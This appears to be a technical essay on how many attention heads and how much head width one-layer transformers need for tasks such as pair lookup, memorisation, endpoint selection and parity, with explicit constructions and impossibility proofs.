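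Greenspan and Wynroe also varied the number and width of the heads. Two heads reached perfect accuracy on signal sequences even at width 1, where each head reads a single number from each token. One head needed a width of at least 4 to do the same. With two heads narrower than 3, training sometimes produced a different solution, which they call split attention, where both heads attend to the same tokens but in different proportions. They found these models much harder to interpret and did not work out the algorithm.

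### One head of width 4

Lawrence Chan, another interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion under *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* that the task is easier than it looks. A single head can attend equally to both signal tokens and, for each one, raise the answers for all the pairs that contain it. The right pair gets a contribution from both tokens. To deal with repeated tokens, each token raises its own repeated pair slightly more than the others. Chan's OV table has one row for each signal token and one column for each pair:

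| | 1-1 | 1-2 | 1-3 | 1-4 | 2-2 | 2-3 | 2-4 | 3-3 | 3-4 | 4-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The head's output is the average of two rows. If the tokens are 1 and 2, the pair 1-2 scores 2, the pairs 1-1 and 2-2 score 1.5, and every other pair scores at most 1. If both tokens are 1, the pair 1-1 scores 3 and each other pair containing a 1 scores 2. The correct pair always scores highest, by 0.5 when the tokens differ and by 1 when they are the same.

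In this solution, each signal token contributes the same amounts whatever the other one is, and the contributions add up. The four-string task has no such additive solution. Chan's matrix has rank 4, which matches the smallest width at which one head succeeded in training.

Chan's second objection is to the word "superposition". Greenspan and Wynroe had said their model's heads compute in superposition, because ten three-token patterns share two heads. In *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024), Chan distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which researchers often conflate. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron or head responds to several unrelated things. Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, is only one possible explanation for it.

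A neuron can also respond to several features because the network stores a few features in perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons. For example, a network can compute xy from (x + y)² and (x − y)², using neurons that respond to both x and y even though the problem has only two dimensions. Rotating the coordinates then separates the features completely, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

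By this standard, the model with two heads of width 5 is not in superposition. Its heads have ten dimensions in total, enough for four signal tokens or even ten separate pairs. Chan describes each head as representing half a feature rather than several.

Chan also suggested that the trained model divides the work because the limited rank of each head introduces errors, and heads with opposite orders could cancel each other's errors. This explanation is less convincing because a table with four rows has rank at most 4, so a width of 5 does not restrict it. The limit could matter only if the noise tokens take up part of the width.

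Wynroe accepted much of the criticism, now agreed that shared work and interference are not enough for true superposition, and was less impressed by the project in retrospect. Wynroe had also found the same one-head solution on paper before training anything. But Wynroe defended the observation that heads reversed their orders in almost all tests, even at widths where the simpler solution was available. Wynroe also defended the observation that a head's output can depend on what is absent from the text, because the head would have attended to a higher-ranked token if there had been one. Finally, Wynroe pointed out that Chan's solution does not explain how two heads of width 1 succeed.

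### A width of 2 is enough

Two dimensions can distinguish any number of tokens, as the circle of tokens shows, and they are enough for this task too. Chan had thought a rank-3 matrix could not come close to the one above, because the head could no longer distinguish the four tokens, but allowed that low-rank approximations might exist.

The construction gives each signal token a number a: 0 for token 1, 1 for token 2, 4 for token 3 and 6 for token 4. Each pair then has an average m, and all ten averages are different:

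| | Token 1 (a = 0) | Token 2 (a = 1) | Token 3 (a = 4) | Token 4 (a = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Token 2 | | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Token 3 | | | 4 | 5 |
| Token 4 | | | | 6 |

If the head attends equally to both signal tokens, it can compute the average for the pair that is present. What remains is to give the highest logit to the answer whose m equals this average. On attending to a token with value a, the OV circuit adds the following amount to the logit of the answer with average m:

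a·m − m²/2

Let M be the average for the pair that is present. Averaging over the two tokens replaces a with M, so the logit of each answer is

M·m − m²/2 = M²/2 − (M − m)²/2

The term M²/2 is the same for every answer, and the last term is zero only for the right one. Every other answer scores lower by (M − m)²/2. The closest averages are 0.5 apart, so the margin is at least 0.125. For tokens 2 and 3, for example, M is 2.5. The right answer scores 3.125, and its closest competitors, with averages 2 and 3, both score 3.

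This OV circuit has rank 2. It reads the value a and the constant 1 from each signal token, then writes the first in proportion to m and the second in proportion to −m²/2. The constant can also contribute a large negative amount for the two tokens that are never answers. The QK circuit needs only rank 1 because it only has to separate signal tokens from everything else.

A single head of width 1 cannot identify the pair by itself. Its output is always a multiple of one vector, so it can favour only two answers, one for positive multiples and one for negative. One head therefore needs a width of at least 2, unless another part of the model supplies the term −m²/2, in which case width 1 would be enough. An output bias could supply this term, and so could the direct term W_U x_i in a model with learned embeddings, since the current token is always 0.

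Two heads of width 1 can each write one term. The first attends equally to the signal tokens and writes a·m. The second can write −m²/2 by attending to token 0, because its output doesn't need to change.

Opposite orders also work at width 1. Suppose the first head reads 3, 1, −1 or −3 when it attends to token 2, 3, 4 or 1, respectively, and the second head reads 4, 2, −2 or −4 when it attends to token 1, 4, 3 or 2. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point in the plane. For example, tokens 3 and 4 give (1, 2), and two copies of token 3 give (1, −2). The ten pairs give points whose directions from the origin are all at least 10° apart. If each answer's output vector has length 1 and points in the direction of its pair, the right answer has the highest logit, as on the circle. This supports Wynroe's account of the width-1 model but does not prove that the trained weights work this way.

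The one-head construction also bears on the argument about superposition, because it represents four signal tokens in two dimensions without storing them as separately readable features. The averages for pairs containing token 2 are 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 3.5, and these alternate with the averages for other pairs, so no cut-off along the line can detect token 2. The head identifies the pair as a whole by a single number, which works only when there are exactly two signal tokens.

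### Why training needed more width

In theory, one head needs width 2, but in training it needed width 4. Two heads of width 1 each succeeded in training, so a total width of 2 was enough when two attention patterns were available.

This may be partly because the narrow one-head solution requires much more precise weights. To give the right answer at least 99% of the probability among the ten answers, the OV entries a·m − m²/2 must be multiplied by about 42, which makes the largest about 760. Chan's matrix must be multiplied by about 11, which makes its largest entry about 32.

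The attention on the two tokens must also be nearly equal. For tokens 1 and 4, with values 0 and 6, a split of about 54 to 46 moves the average halfway to the average for the next pair, so the two pairs tie. Chan's solution works with much more uneven attention, and for the same two tokens it gives the correct pair as long as neither token gets two thirds of the attention.

The training procedure may also affect how wide a model needs to be. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained one-layer transformers with one head and a feed-forward layer to memorise random facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For each set of facts, they searched for the smallest embedding dimension at which the model recalled every object correctly.

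When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, this dimension grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75. When they also tuned the weight decay and the learning-rate schedule, it grew only logarithmically, and 19 dimensions were enough for 49,920 facts. Training on the full dataset at every step instead of on random batches lowered the required dimension further. Runs close to the minimum dimension took far more steps to converge. A more thorough search might therefore find one-head solutions to the pair task at width 2 or 3, but nobody has reported one.

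### Twenty-five pairs on a torus

The answers in the pair task have a helpful structure, because the token 3 can contribute to the answer for every pair that contains it. A random table has no such structure. Yann Chevaleyre's group at Paris Dauphine University studied this case in a model small enough to draw. The input is an ordered pair of tokens from a set of five, and each of the 25 possible pairs has a randomly chosen next token. The model has one attention-only layer, three embedding dimensions and three heads of width 3. The group wanted to know whether the heads divide the table between them, each memorising some of the pairs.

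To make the model easier to draw, the researchers moved layer normalisation to just after the token embedding. It subtracts the mean of the three coordinates, which puts every vector on a plane, and then fixes the vectors' length, which puts them all on a circle. Each token is therefore an angle, and we can plot a pair of tokens as a point (θ₁, θ₂) in a square. Since 360° is the same angle as 0°, opposite sides of the square join to form a torus, the surface of a ring. The 25 inputs form a five-by-five grid on it, because each token has the same angle in both positions.

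A head has only two positions to attend to, so its attention pattern is a single number at each point of the torus. Let u₁ and u₂ be the vectors at the two positions, each the sum of a token's embedding and a position vector. The head attends equally to both when

u₂ᵀ W_QK (u₂ − u₁) = 0

This equation defines a boundary on the torus. On one side, the head mostly copies information from the first token, and on the other side from the second. In terms of the angles, the left-hand side of the equation is a sum of sines and cosines.

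The head width determines how flexible the boundary is. W_QK is a 3 × 3 matrix, so a head of width 3 can choose all nine entries freely. At width 1 the matrix has rank 1, which leaves five free parameters, and the expression splits into two factors:

(q · u₂) × (k · (u₂ − u₁)) = 0

Here q and k are the head's single query and key directions. The first factor depends only on the second token, so it contributes at most two straight lines across the torus. The second factor is zero where the two positions have equal keys, which gives a curve. One of the five parameters only changes how sharply attention switches at the boundary, so the other four determine the boundary's shape. At width 3, the expression does not have to factor, and the boundary can take many more shapes.

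After the attention layer, each input is a point x in three-dimensional space, and the prediction is the token c whose unembedding vector w_c has the largest dot product with x. Making x longer does not change which dot product is largest, so only its direction matters, and we can plot the directions on a sphere. The unembedding divides the sphere into cells, one for each token, with boundaries where two tokens have equal dot products with x. The model has memorised an input when its point lies in the correct token's cell.

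On the torus, these cells become coloured regions with very intricate borders. The researchers attribute this intricacy mainly to the flexibility of the attention patterns. The edges in the heads' combined output come directly from the boundaries of the individual heads, but the borders between predicted tokens do not correspond to them in any simple way.

### How much three heads can memorise

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024) proved in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* that one attention layer can memorise at least H·d_head + d inputs, whatever the right answers are. With an embedding dimension of 3 and three heads of width 3, this guarantees 12 of the 25 pairs, and eight such heads would be enough for all 25.

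A small model is limited by how freely its heads can place the inputs. The output side is less of a constraint because tokens on a circle need only two dimensions.

Trained models exceed the guaranteed minimum. With 2 dimensions and 10 tokens, the number of memorised pairs grew with the number of heads about 1.3 times as fast as the theorem guarantees. With 10 dimensions and 50 tokens, it grew in proportion to the number of heads but roughly with the square of the head width. Dana and colleagues think wider heads help because their attention patterns are more flexible, which fits the step from five parameters to nine. But with 50 dimensions and 200 tokens, the growth with width was only linear. They did not investigate the discrepancy, but suggest that difficulties in training the smaller models may have made the growth look quadratic.

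Basareh and colleagues found that models with d = 3 and a feed-forward layer memorised 34 facts on average, more than the 25 in the five-by-five table. However, those facts used only three relations. When they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 subjects and one relation to 96 subjects and 96 relations, the required dimension rose from 6 to 45. A square table, like the five-by-five one, is much harder to memorise than a long table with few columns and the same number of facts.

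### The search for a division of labour

The Dauphine researchers tested in three ways whether each head memorises its own share of the table. They first measured the accuracy of each head alone. If the heads divided the pairs cleanly, each would be right on a different set and the three accuracies would add up to 100%, but they did not. The test is harsh, though, because the heads were never trained to work alone.

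They then gradually varied the heads' contributions, using three weights that add up to 1. Accuracy over the whole table was highest when the weights were equal, as in training. For the pairs that share a particular answer, the result depended on the model's random initialization. Sometimes one head was mostly responsible, sometimes two were needed together or one was useless, and sometimes there was no visible pattern.

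The last test forced the heads to divide the memorisation. The first head was trained and frozen, then the next was trained to correct the remaining errors, and so on. This worked less well than training all three heads together, even though the first head had extra training time. For a model this size, making heads memorise one after another wastes capacity.

The proof by Dana and colleagues suggests why we should not expect the heads to divide the work. They choose attention patterns that make the heads' combined readings linearly independent across the inputs, then solve one system of linear equations for all the heads' output matrices at once. Each head can contribute to every answer, and the equations do not favour a solution in which it contributes to only a few. With eight heads of width 3, a neat division might also exist, but a training objective that measures only prediction error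 does not favour it. The Dauphine researchers reached a similar view and proposed adding a penalty to training to get heads that people can understand. However, their evidence comes mainly from three heads, which is fewer than the theorem requires for the whole table.

A way to divide the work among heads is easier to find when the data has parts, like the two regression tasks of He and colleagues. For stored facts, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction with one head for each relation, such as birthplace or occupation. Each subject's embedding has one block per relation, containing a code for the right answer. The relation in the question determines which block the model must read. With N subjects and R relations, the construction works with heads of width 6 log N, an embedding dimension a little over 6R log N, and no feed-forward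 layer.

Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether training assigns heads to relations in this way. In their main experiments, attention was uniform and a feed-forward layer selected the answer. Those models learned embeddings from which a linear readout could recover the answer for each relation. With 4,096 subjects, 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, the embedding was too narrow for all the facts, and 78 to 84% of the wrong answers were the same subject's answer for another relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

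## Choosing one of two tokens: a wide head fails and two narrow heads succeed

In the Endpoint Selection Problem, a model must return one of two tokens, and a third token determines which. *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa et al., 2026) introduced the problem and proved that a single attention head cannot solve it in general, however wide it is. The paper also gave a two-head solution with an embedding dimension of 5.

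The problem uses a directed graph, which is a set of points, called vertices, with arrows between some of them. Each input consists of four tokens, (u, v, i, #). The tokens u and v are the start and end of an arrow, the selector i is either 1 or 2, and # is the same in every input. The model, a one-layer attention-only transformer, must output u if i is 1 and v if i is 2. It gives its answer at the last position, which holds #. A graph with m arrows gives 2m inputs, all equally likely.

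### Why the fixed query matters

Because the model always answers at #, the head's query never changes, and each token's attention score depends only on its identity and position. The selector can draw attention away from u and v, but it reduces both weights in the same proportion. If u gets twice as much attention as v when the selector is 1, it also gets twice as much when the selector is 2. The selector can also contribute to the head's output, but its contribution cannot depend on u and v.

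Hsu and Xu (2026) point out in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* that the difficulty disappears if the model answers at the selector's position. The selector then supplies the query, which can match the first position for selector 1 and the second for selector 2, so a single head copies the right vertex.

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of query for a larger task, Index Lookup, in which the model receives N symbols followed by a number p and must return the symbol at position p. In the paper's construction, each position has its own vector, nearly perpendicular to all the others, and the number p produces the vector of position p as its query. One layer can therefore find any of the N symbols with a width that grows only as log N and a small feed-forward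 network to clean up the result. One attention head fails on the Endpoint Selection Problem, even though it has only two positions to choose from, because the number is not the query in that problem.

With a fixed query, the task resembles a two-step search. Tesfaye and colleagues rewrite the input a, b, i, # as 1, a, 2, b, #, i, #, which makes it an instance of the two-hop induction task. Starting from the final #, the model would find the earlier # and the i after it, then find the earlier i and the correct vertex after that. The extra tokens are the same in every input, so the proof that one head fails at endpoint selection also covers two-hop induction.

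### Four requirements that contradict each other

The smallest graph with a cycle has two vertices, a and b, and the arrows a→b and b→a. It gives four inputs, and for each, the sign of the logit of a minus the logit of b determines whether the output is a or b.

The head's output is a weighted average, so this number is a sum of contributions, one from each token, divided by the sum of the exponentiated scores. The divisor is positive, so it doesn't affect the sign and we can ignore it. Let P_ab be the total contribution, before division, of the two vertices and # when a comes first, and let P_ba be the same total when b comes first. Let S₁ and S₂ be the contributions of the two selectors, also before division.

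| Input | Right answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| a b 1 # | a | P_ab + S₁ > 0 |
| a b 2 # | b | P_ab + S₂ < 0 |
| b a 1 # | b | P_ba + S₁ < 0 |
| b a 2 # | a | P_ba + S₂ > 0 |

Adding the two requirements for answer a gives P_ab + P_ba + S₁ + S₂ > 0. Adding the two for answer b gives P_ab + P_ba + S₁ + S₂ < 0. The same sum cannot be both positive and negative, so no weights satisfy all four requirements.

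The same arithmetic showed that skip-trigrams that only add up cannot solve the four-string task. Unlike that argument, this one includes the competition for attention, because each contribution contains the token's exponentiated score and the competition affects only the divisor.

Increasing the head's width or precision cannot help, because P_ab, P_ba, S₁ and S₂ are single real numbers whatever the size of the head, and no four real numbers meet the requirements. Earlier lower bounds for one-layer transformers applied only when width and precision were limited.

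The direct term W_U x_i does not help either, because at # it adds the same constant to the logit difference for every input. Multiplying this constant by the divisor gives a sum with one term per token, and these terms can be absorbed into the P and S values without changing the argument. Viswanathan's post *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR* applies the same reasoning to a head that must tell whether two bits differ.

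### From two arrows to any cycle

In a longer cycle, different arrows compare different pairs of logits. P_uv and S_i must therefore stand for vectors, namely the undivided vectors that the head writes. If w_u is the output vector of vertex u, the arrow u→v requires

(P_uv + S₁) · (w_u − w_v) > 0 > (P_uv + S₂) · (w_u − w_v)

Tesfaye and colleagues use induction on the length of the cycle. Suppose a→b and b→c are consecutive arrows. When we add their requirements, w_b cancels in the selectors' terms and leaves S₁ · (w_a − w_c) on one side and S₂ · (w_a − w_c) on the other. The remaining terms sum to a number that does not depend on the selector, so the result has the same form as the requirement for a single arrow a→c. A solution for a cycle of k + 1 arrows would therefore give a solution for a cycle of k arrows, and eventually for a cycle of two arrows, which has no solution.

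A shorter route is to add the requirements around the whole cycle at once. The differences w_u − w_v then sum to zero, so the selectors drop out. The remaining sum, of P_uv · (w_u − w_v) over all the arrows, would have to be positive for selector 1 and negative for selector 2.

### How well one head can do

In a graph without cycles, we can number the vertices so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one. One head can then solve the task by using this order in place of position. The head gives slightly more attention to the vertex in first position, so it selects u when the selector is 1. Selector 2 adds a bonus to each vertex's logit that increases with the vertex's number, so the head selects v, which always has the higher number.

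For example, take the vertices A, B and C, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a vertex adds 10.5 to its own logit from the first position and 10 from the second. Selector 1 adds nothing, and selector 2 adds 1, 2 and 3 to the logits of A, B and C. The table gives the totals before division.

| Input | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B 1 # | 10.5 | 10 | 0 | A, right |
| A B 2 # | 11.5 | 12 | 3 | B, right |
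| B C 1 # | 0 | 10.5 | 10 | B, right |
| B C 2 # | 1 | 12.5 | 13 | C, right |
| C A 1 # | 10 | 0 | 10.5 | C, right |
| C A 2 # | 11 | 2 | 13.5 | C, wrong |

The arrow C→A closes a cycle and runs against the numbering, so the head gets one of its two inputs wrong. The general construction by Tesfaye and colleagues works the same way, with n + 1 dimensions for n vertices.

No single head can do better than this on a graph with cycles. Consider the arrows for which a head gets both inputs right. They cannot contain a cycle, because the proof above would apply to it, so there are at most as many of them as in the largest acyclic subgraph, written MAS. Every other arrow causes at least one error among the 2m inputs. The construction causes exactly one if its numbering follows the largest acyclic subgraph. The lowest possible error rate is therefore

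(m − |MAS|) / (2m) = 1/2 − |MAS|/(2m)

Removing one arrow from a cycle of eight makes it acyclic, so the best error rate is 1/16. In a complete directed graph, with arrows both ways between every two vertices, half the arrows agree with any numbering, so the best error rate is 1/4 (75% accuracy). No graph is worse than that for a single head, because either a numbering or its reverse agrees with at least half the arrows.

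Finding the largest acyclic subgraph is an NP-complete problem, so finding the best one-head model for an arbitrary graph is just as hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method, including gradient descent, can guarantee an error rate within a factor of 1.36 of the best. These limits apply to the worst case. For a complete graph, any numbering is optimal, so the search is trivial.

### Two heads in five dimensions

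With a second head, the model can change the balance between u and v. One head attends to the first position and the other to the second. The selector switches off the head for the unselected vertex by drawing that head's attention to itself and writing nothing, as the letter B does in the four-string task.

Three of the five dimensions serve the two positions and the query, and the other two hold the vertex's place on a circle. Vertex ℓ of n is at angle θ = 2πℓ/n.

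| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Query | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex in first place | 1 | 0 | 0 | cos θ, sin θ |
| Vertex in second place | 0 | 1 | 0 | cos θ, sin θ |
| Selector 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Selector 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| # | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The first head's QK circuit maps the query coordinate of # to the "Position 1" coordinate, multiplied by a constant s. The second head does the same for "Position 2". Both OV circuits copy only the circle coordinates. The QK circuits have rank 1 and the OV circuits have rank 2, so a head width of 2 is enough.

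Suppose the selector is 2. In the first head, u scores s, the selector scores 2s, and v and # score 0, so for large s nearly all the attention goes to the selector and the head writes almost nothing. In the second head, v scores s and everything else scores 0, so the head writes v's place on the circle. The unembedding then takes the dot product of this output with each vertex's place, which gives v the highest logit. With selector 1, the two heads swap roles.

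This solution differs from the one Tesfaye and colleagues published, because theirs fails for larger graphs. They start with a model of n + 3 dimensions, in which every vertex has its own coordinate. Their selector lowers its own score in the wanted head but does not draw attention away from the unwanted vertex. With selector 2, the two heads together give u a weight of about 0.69 and v about 0.75. This small lead is enough when every vertex has its own coordinate, because no third vertex gets a logit above zero.

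This is not enough on the circle, because the weighted sum of two vertices' positions points somewhere between them, and with five or more vertices, another vertex can lie there. With five vertices, if u and v are two steps apart, the vertex between them gets a logit of 0.44, while v gets only 0.19. The theorem is still true, because adding a selector that absorbs the unwanted head's attention repairs the proof.

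The repair works only if the heads suppress u strongly enough. The output points closer to v than to any other vertex as long as the ratio of the total weight on u to the total weight on v is below sin(π/n). In the construction above, this ratio is approximately 2e^(−s), so s must grow roughly as the logarithm of n. With s = 5, the ratio is 0.0136, which is small enough for up to about 230 vertices.

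Precision must also grow as log n, because the margin between neighbours on the circle shrinks as n grows, and the model has to store sines and cosines finely enough to preserve it. Tesfaye and colleagues round them to steps of about 1/n³, which takes roughly 3 log₂ n bits, or 30 bits for 1,000 vertices. A better encoding might lower the factor of 3, but with a fixed number of dimensions, precision must still grow logarithmically because each vertex needs its own vector. The model with n + 3 dimensions works at constant precision.

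### What training finds

Tesfaye and colleagues trained one-layer models without feed-forward layers on several kinds of graph and measured the share of all 2m inputs that each model got right. The models differ slightly from those in the theorems because they include residual connections and layer normalisation, and use the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

On complete graphs with 4 to 128 vertices, two heads reached 100% accuracy at every size. Single heads stayed below the theoretical maximum of 75%, even with far more dimensions than vertices. Their best accuracies at four graph sizes ranged from 64.55% to 72.4%.

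On smaller graphs, the best one-head results came closer to the theoretical limit, and in one case reached it:

| Graph | Best possible with one head | Best trained head |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 8 vertices | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 14 vertices, acyclic after removing one arrow | 33 of 34 | 32 of 34 |
| 22 vertices, acyclic after removing two arrows | 54 of 56 | 50 of 56 |
| Complete graph on 8 vertices | 84 of 112 | 81 of 112 |

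These are the best of more than 30 runs for the eight-vertex graphs and more than 50 for the other two, so a single unlucky run does not explain the gaps. On complete graphs, any numbering of the vertices would give 75%, so the difficulty of the search does not explain them either. Tesfaye and colleagues do not investigate why training fails to find one of these solutions.

Trained two-head models also fall short of the theory, but only in that they need a larger embedding dimension. On complete graphs, the dimension they needed appeared to grow as the logarithm of the number of vertices, whereas five dimensions are enough in theory. The five-dimensional solution relies on tiny margins between neighbours on the circle, and training has trouble with such margins in other tasks too.

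Tesfaye and colleagues tested acyclic graphs using transitive tournaments, in which every vertex has an arrow to every higher-numbered one. Single heads came close to full accuracy with a dimension that grew more slowly than the number of vertices, so the n + 1 dimensions in the construction are probably more than necessary. With two heads, a constant dimension was enough.

### Adding a feed-forward layer

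The impossibility result assumes that a linear map reads the answer from the head's output. Hsu and Xu note that a single head followed by a neural network can approximate essentially any function, given enough dimensions or precision. For the graph with a→b and b→a, two hidden neurons are enough. Suppose the vertices contribute +1 when a comes first and −1 when b comes first, selector 1 contributes +1, and selector 2 contributes −1. If both selectors get the same attention score, the divisor is the same for all four inputs and we can leave it out.

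| Input | Sum | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| a b 1 # | 2 | a |
| a b 2 # | 0 | b |
| b a 1 # | 0 | b |
| b a 2 # | −2 | a |

No single threshold separates 2 and −2 from 0, but their absolute values can be separated from 0, and a feed-forward layer can compute the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The head's output therefore contained the information needed for the answer, but a linear map cannot extract it.

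In an appendix, Tesfaye and colleagues tested how large such a network must be in practice. For complete graphs with 4 to 128 vertices, they looked for the smallest two-head attention-only model and the smallest one-head model with a feed-forward layer that solved the task almost perfectly. Eleven of the twelve models they report reached 100%, and the other reached 98.81%. The two designs needed similar numbers of parameters, about 2,500 at most.

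This result weakens their broader suggestion that heads act as discrete units of computational power. The suggestion holds for attention-only models, and Rajaraman and colleagues later extended it to a version of the task with k selectors, which needs exactly k + 1 heads in such models. But full transformers normally have a feed-forward layer after attention, and on this task that layer can replace the second head with few or no extra resources.

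Tesfaye and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out feed-forward layers, residual connections and the dynamics of training. Two attention layers with one head each can also solve the task. The selector's position can retrieve the right vertex in the first layer, and # can copy it from there in the second.

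## Parity: one head for every bit

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, parity is exclusive or (XOR). Changing any one bit changes the parity, so on random strings a model that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing.

In September 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a one-layer attention-only transformer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, whatever its embedding dimension and precision. The model reads the bits, followed by a fixed token "?", and answers at the position of "?". Parity therefore separates k heads from k + 1 for every k, while the endpoint selection task of Tesfaye and colleagues separated one head from two.

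### One head and two bits

Take the logit for "even" minus the logit for "odd". This number must be positive for the inputs 00 and 11 and negative for 01 and 10. As in the proof for endpoint selection, the query is fixed and the softmax divisor is positive, so with one head the sign depends only on N, the sum of the tokens' contributions before division. Each bit's contribution depends on that bit alone:

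N(x₁, x₂) = u + f(x₁) + g(x₂)

Here u is the contribution of "?" itself. It follows that

N(0,0) + N(1,1) = N(0,1) + N(1,0)

because both sides equal 2u + f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1). Parity requires the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, so one head cannot compute it.

The divisor also splits into one term per bit, so some weighted average of the head's output vectors for 00 and 11 equals some weighted average of its outputs for 01 and 10. The line segment between the first two outputs therefore meets the segment between the other two, and no flat boundary can separate the pairs in any number of dimensions.

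The four-string skip-trigram task is two-bit parity with different tokens. If A and C stand for 0, and B and D for 1, the answer is T when the bits are equal and F when they differ. The current token Q corresponds to "?". One head is therefore not enough, and the two heads in Shlegeris's solution are the minimum.

A single head can still compute many functions of n bits. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* that these are exactly the linear threshold functions. A linear threshold function gives each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1 and compares the total with a threshold. AND, OR and majority are linear threshold functions, but XOR is not.

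Their work began with a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). A linear readout recovered parity only weakly from any single head's output, but almost perfectly from the heads' combined output. The one-head theorem helps explain this, because it shows that no linear readout of a single head can be fully accurate. It does not explain how the computation is divided among the trained heads.

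### Why k heads fail on k + 1 bits

With two heads, the output is a sum of two fractions, N₁/D₁ + N₂/D₂. Multiplying by both divisors does not change its sign and gives

F = N₁D₂ + N₂D₁

Each N and each D is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one bit. Expanding F gives products of two factors, one from each head, so each product depends on at most two bits. If the input has three bits, every product is independent of at least one of them.

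We give each of the eight inputs a plus sign if its parity is even and a minus sign if it is odd, then add up the signed values of F. A product that depends only on the first and third bits has the same value for 000 and 010, but these inputs have opposite signs, so the two values cancel. Its values for the other six inputs cancel in pairs in the same way. Every product in F omits at least one bit, so the signed values of each product add up to zero, and so do those of F.

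If the model computed parity, F would be positive for every input with a plus sign and negative for every input with a minus sign. All eight signed values would then be positive, so they could not add up to zero. The same argument works for k heads and k + 1 bits, because each product then has k factors. For one head and two bits, the argument reduces to the identity above.

The proof uses only the fact that each term depends on at most one bit. It therefore holds however the model represents bits and positions, even with extra dimensions or extra precision.

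A month earlier, in August 2026, Hsu and Xu reached the same head count for a model without position vectors. They noted that F is a polynomial in the input bits whose degree is at most the number of heads. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a polynomial whose sign gives the parity of n bits must have degree at least n. The lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues covers more models because it allows any vector for each combination of token and position.

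### Two heads for two bits

Let c be the number of ones in the input. For two bits, the output must be positive at c = 0, negative at c = 1 and positive at c = 2. The polynomial (c − 0.5)(c − 1.5) has these signs. Dividing it by (c + 1)(c + 2), which is always positive, leaves the signs unchanged and allows us to split it into two fractions:

(c + 4.75)/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2)

Each head produces one fraction, whose denominator is the sum of the exponentiated scores. In the first head, a 0 has an exponentiated score of 0.5 and a 1 has 1.5, so for two bits with c ones the sum is 0.5(2 − c) + 1.5c = c + 1. In the second head, the exponentiated scores are 1 and 2, so the sum is c + 2. The token "?" gets a very low score in both heads, so we can ignore it.

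The numerator comes from what the heads write. In the first head, a 0 must contribute 4.75 and a 1 must contribute 2.25, since 0.5(2 − c) × 4.75 + 1.5c × 2.25 = c + 4.75. In the second head, a 0 must contribute −4.375 and a 1 must contribute −2.1875.

| Input | c | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 4.75 | −4.375 | 0.375 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 2.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 |
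| 11 | 2 | 2.25 | −2.188 | 0.063 |

The first head's output falls steadily as c grows and the second head's rises steadily, so neither head alone can single out c = 1. But at c = 1, the first head has covered three quarters of the distance between its two end values, while the second has covered only two thirds. This difference makes the total dip below zero.

For k bits, Rajaraman and colleagues use a polynomial with k sign changes, one between each pair of neighbouring values of c, and split it into k fractions with the divisors c + 1 to c + k. As k grows, the heads' outputs must cancel more exactly. With ten heads and five ones among ten bits, the largest fraction is about 880,000, while the fractions add up to about 8 × 10⁻⁸. This cancellation needs about thirteen significant digits, and standard 32-bit numbers hold about seven. The evenly spaced divisors simplify the proof, but other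 divisors might need less precision.

*How many attention heads do you need to do XOR* gives a more robust solution for two bits, in which one head detects a 0 and the other detects a 1. Suppose each head gives matching tokens an attention score of 1 and a value of 1, and gives all other tokens 0 for both. The two heads' outputs then sum to 0.84 when the bits are equal and 1.15 when they differ, so a threshold of 1 separates the cases.

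### Functions that depend only on the number of ones

Parity is the hardest case in a larger family, the symmetric functions, which depend only on c, the number of bits that are on. Hsu and Xu, and independently Viswanathan and colleagues, proved that the number of heads a symmetric function needs is exactly the number of times its value changes as c goes from 0 to n. Majority changes once and needs one head. "Exactly one bit is on" changes twice (for n of at least 2) and needs two. Parity changes at every step, so it needs n.

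Viswanathan and colleagues left most of the mathematics to an AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they gave a precise statement of the problem but no web access. In about nine and a half hours, it derived the general lower bound and the exact count for symmetric functions. The proof checker Lean later verified the proofs.

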